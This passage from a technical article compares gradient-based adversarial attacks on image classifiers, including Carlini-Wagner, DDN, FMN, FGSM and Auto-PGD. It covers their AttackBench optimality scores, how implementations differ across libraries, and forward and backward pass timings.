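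The result depends on the weight c. On the three-pixel classifier, moving in the best L2 direction lowers the margin at a rate of 2.29. With c = 0.4, the penalty falls at a rate of 0.92 while the perturbation grows at a rate of 1, so the minimum is at zero perturbation. With c = 0.5, the penalty falls at a rate of 1.15, so the minimum is on the boundary, at a distance of 0.175.

Nobody knows the right weight for a real image in advance, so the attack searches for it by bisection and repeats the whole optimisation for each weight it tries. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), Pintor, Roli and colleagues tried nine weights with up to 250 steps each, or up to 2,250 gradient calls per image. Many implementations allow 10,000 steps per weight by default, so Cinà and colleagues shortened the attack to fit their budget.

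### DDN and FMN: adjusting the allowed norm

DDN ("decoupling direction and norm") removes the penalty weight. The gradient sets the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule sets its length, which shrinks after a success and grows after a failure. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, report L2 norms comparable to those of the best attacks of the time with as few as 100 iterations.

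Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to other norms with the fast minimum-norm attack, FMN. Each iteration makes one gradient call and works as follows:

1. Compute the margin and its gradient at the current image.
2. If the attack has not yet found an adversarial example, estimate the distance to the boundary from the margin and the gradient, and set the limit ε accordingly.
3. If it has found one, reduce ε by a small percentage when the current image is adversarial and increase it when it isn't. The percentage shrinks over the run.
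4. Move the image along the gradient to lower the margin, then bring the perturbation back within ε and clip the pixels to the valid range.

On the three-pixel classifier, the first estimate under the L-infinity norm is 0.4/3.5 = 0.114, which is exactly the threshold step. If the move in step 4 is large, bringing it back within the limit changes every pixel by the full 0.114, up or down. In that case, FMN starts with the same perturbation as minimal-perturbation FGSM, but uses its remaining gradients to correct the direction as well as the size.

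Pintor and colleagues compared five attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. FAB and Brendel-Bethge both use gradients to follow the decision boundary towards the original image. The table shows median L2 norms after 1,000 queries, where a query is a forward pass:

| Attack | Best settings for each image | One setting for all images | Queries to get within 10% of the final size |
|---|---|---|---|
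| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 18 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | 67 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 0.63 | 0.86 | 22 |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 13 |
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 28 |

The results in the first column took more queries than they appear to, because Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image and kept the best result. FMN's 0.61 therefore required at least 10,000 queries. With one setting for all images, DDN and FMN perform almost equally well. The last column shows that most of the 1,000 queries go towards the final 10% of the improvement.

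This comparison leaves out FGSM, but Brendel and colleagues' 2017 tests on ResNet-50 included it. DeepFool used 37 backward passes and reached a median root-mean-square change of 0.00027 per input value, compared with about 0.0010 for the FGSM search. The spacing of FGSM's grid may account for part of the gap. Carlini-Wagner used over 400 times as many backward passes as DeepFool, but its median change was larger, at 0.00047.

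### Which attacks lead

These are the three highest global optimality scores in AttackBench for each norm and dataset:

| Norm | Images | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%, Auto-PGD 97.5%, basic iterative method 94.6% |
| L-infinity | ImageNet | Targeted Auto-PGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2%, FMN 98.2% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | DDN 92.9%, Auto-PGD 92.9%, targeted Auto-PGD 92.2% |
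| L2 | ImageNet | DDN 98.6%, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1%, basic iterative method 97.3% |

Targeted Auto-PGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. PDPGD resembles Carlini-Wagner but adjusts the penalty weight during a single run. With AttackBench's search over perturbation limits, Auto-PGD matches or beats most attacks designed to minimise the perturbation, although it was not designed for that purpose.

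Some AttackBench authors also created the DDN and FMN attacks and AdvLib, the library used for many of the best results. However, they did not create Auto-PGD, which leads under L-infinity. Their code is public, so others can check the ranking.

FGSM is among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, with a global optimality of 62.9%. Here it is beside other attacks, with the average number of passes on the undefended network:

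| Attack | Forward + backward passes | Undefended | Obfuscated gradient | Adversarial training with augmentation | Average of all five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM search | 40 + 20 | 56.2% | 51.8% | 60.3% | 62.9% |
| Trust-region attack | 10 + 14 | 84.9% | 64.1% | 92.1% | 81.4% |
| DeepFool | 48 + 47 | 67.0% | 0.9% | 59.7% | 46.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 758 + 756 | 61.0% | 81.4% | 94.9% | 63.0% |
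| FMN | 1,000 + 1,000 | 97.0% | 81.1% | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 707 + 659 | 99.5% | 94.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

The trust-region attack repeatedly uses a linear estimate but limits each step to a region where the estimate seems reliable. On the undefended network, it closes about two thirds of the gap between FGSM and targeted Auto-PGD with 14 backward passes. It needs more on some defended networks, up to 104 on the one with an obfuscated gradient, but still far fewer than FMN's 1,000. Most of the improvement over FGSM therefore comes from the first few dozen gradients.

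DeepFool beats FGSM on the undefended network but scores only 0.9% on the one with an obfuscated gradient. It changed the label on 91.8% of images there, so the low score must come from perturbations that were far too large. DeepFool calculates its step length from the gradient's magnitude, which may be misleading on such a network. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs and finds the step length by trying different values. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the leading attacks also separate the step length from the gradient's magnitude, and that the best ones reduce their step size as they run.

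Under L2, the version of FGSM that follows the gradient itself scores 37.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for Foolbox's DeepFool and 92.9% for DDN.

A different budget could change the ranking. In Liu and colleagues' tests with a fixed perturbation limit, Auto-PGD did poorly with 20 or fewer iterations and levelled off only after about 500. A ranking at 2,000 passes suits an attack like this, but doesn't show which attack to choose for a budget of only 20 gradients.

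### One attack, several implementations

Cinà and colleagues ranked each implementation separately, using the attack's original code where available and versions from six libraries, including Foolbox, ART and TorchAttacks. They kept the default settings, with the exception of Carlini-Wagner. The same attack often scored very differently:

- **Auto-PGD in ART** scored 25.6% on CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, while the original code scored 90.9%. ART starts from five random points instead of one, which uses up the budget before the search reaches small limits.
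- **The original Auto-PGD code** scored 39.1% on ImageNet under L-infinity, while AdvLib's version scored 97.0%. The original uses cross-entropy by default. AdvLib uses a loss based on the difference between the leading scores.
- **FAB and some versions of Carlini-Wagner** compute the gradients of two scores separately and then subtract them. Subtracting the scores first would require one backward pass instead of two.

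Some programs also crash. The original Brendel-Bethge code fails if any image in the batch lacks a misclassified starting point, TorchAttacks' DeepFool can fail on certain labels, and Foolbox's FMN can fail under the L0 norm, which counts the changed values. Cinà and colleagues mention five programming errors but describe only these three.

At least one result looks wrong. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD makes one forward pass and no backward passes and has a success rate of 5.2%, but its local optimality is 66.0%, higher than FGSM's. An attack that makes a single prediction on the original image can't find a perturbation, so its local optimality should be zero. Small differences near the bottom of the ranking therefore deserve little weight.

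### From calls to seconds

AttackBench counts a backward pass the same as a forward pass, and its timings on NVIDIA V100 graphics cards suggest that the two take nearly the same time. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, AdvLib's PGD took 260.9 seconds for 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, apparently for a batch of 128 images. AdvLib's FAB took 268.1 seconds for 363 forward and 1,629 backward passes. If the passes account for all of this time, a forward pass takes 0.126 seconds and a backward pass 0.137. The same calculation with the original FAB code gives 0.120 and 0.142 seconds.

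A backward pass therefore takes about 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as a forward pass, and a gradient call takes as long as 2.1 to 2.2 predictions, close to the lower end of the theoretical range of two to five. The estimate also fits FGSM, whose 40 forward and 20 backward passes should take 7.6 to 7.8 seconds. The TorchAttacks implementation took 7.8 seconds.

Liu and colleagues timed PGD steps on an NVIDIA L40S, a newer card than the V100, which dates from 2017. Their figures cover complete steps, so they combine the forward and backward passes. A step on a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 took 7.3 milliseconds for 32 images and 12.2 for 128, so the larger batch cut the time per image by more than half. A vision transformer for ImageNet took about 2.9 milliseconds per image with either batch size. On a small network, minimal-perturbation FGSM can therefore save time by batching its steps, whereas an iterative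 attack must compute its gradients one after another.

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) predict the gradient instead of computing it. They report 532% more successful attacks per second, at a lower success rate. They also stop the forward pass early, so the gain does not isolate the time taken by the backward pass.

An attack's running time can depend more on the library that implements it than on whether its passes are forward or backward. On the undefended network, Foolbox's FGSM took 30.2 seconds and TorchAttacks' took 7.8, though both used the same number of passes and got the same score. For PGD, AdvLib took 260.9 seconds and Foolbox took 727.3. Much of the PGD difference is probably because AdvLib can use a different perturbation limit for each image in a batch.

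The table compares times and scores on the undefended CIFAR-10 network under L-infinity. The first row is an estimate from the rates above:

| Attack | Time | Local optimality |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM search with a stored gradient | about 2.7 s | 56.2% |
| Trust-region attack, AdvLib | 3.5 s | 84.9% |
| FGSM search, TorchAttacks | 7.8 s | 56.2% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 12.9 s | 67.0% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, AdvLib | 169.1 s | 99.4% |
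| FMN, original code | 264.4 s | 97.0% |

Storing the gradient would make the FGSM search almost three times as fast, but the trust-region attack takes less than a second longer and finds much smaller perturbations. If FGSM also used nine predictions instead of 20, as in the combined coarse-and-fine search on the three-pixel classifier, it would take about 1.4 seconds.
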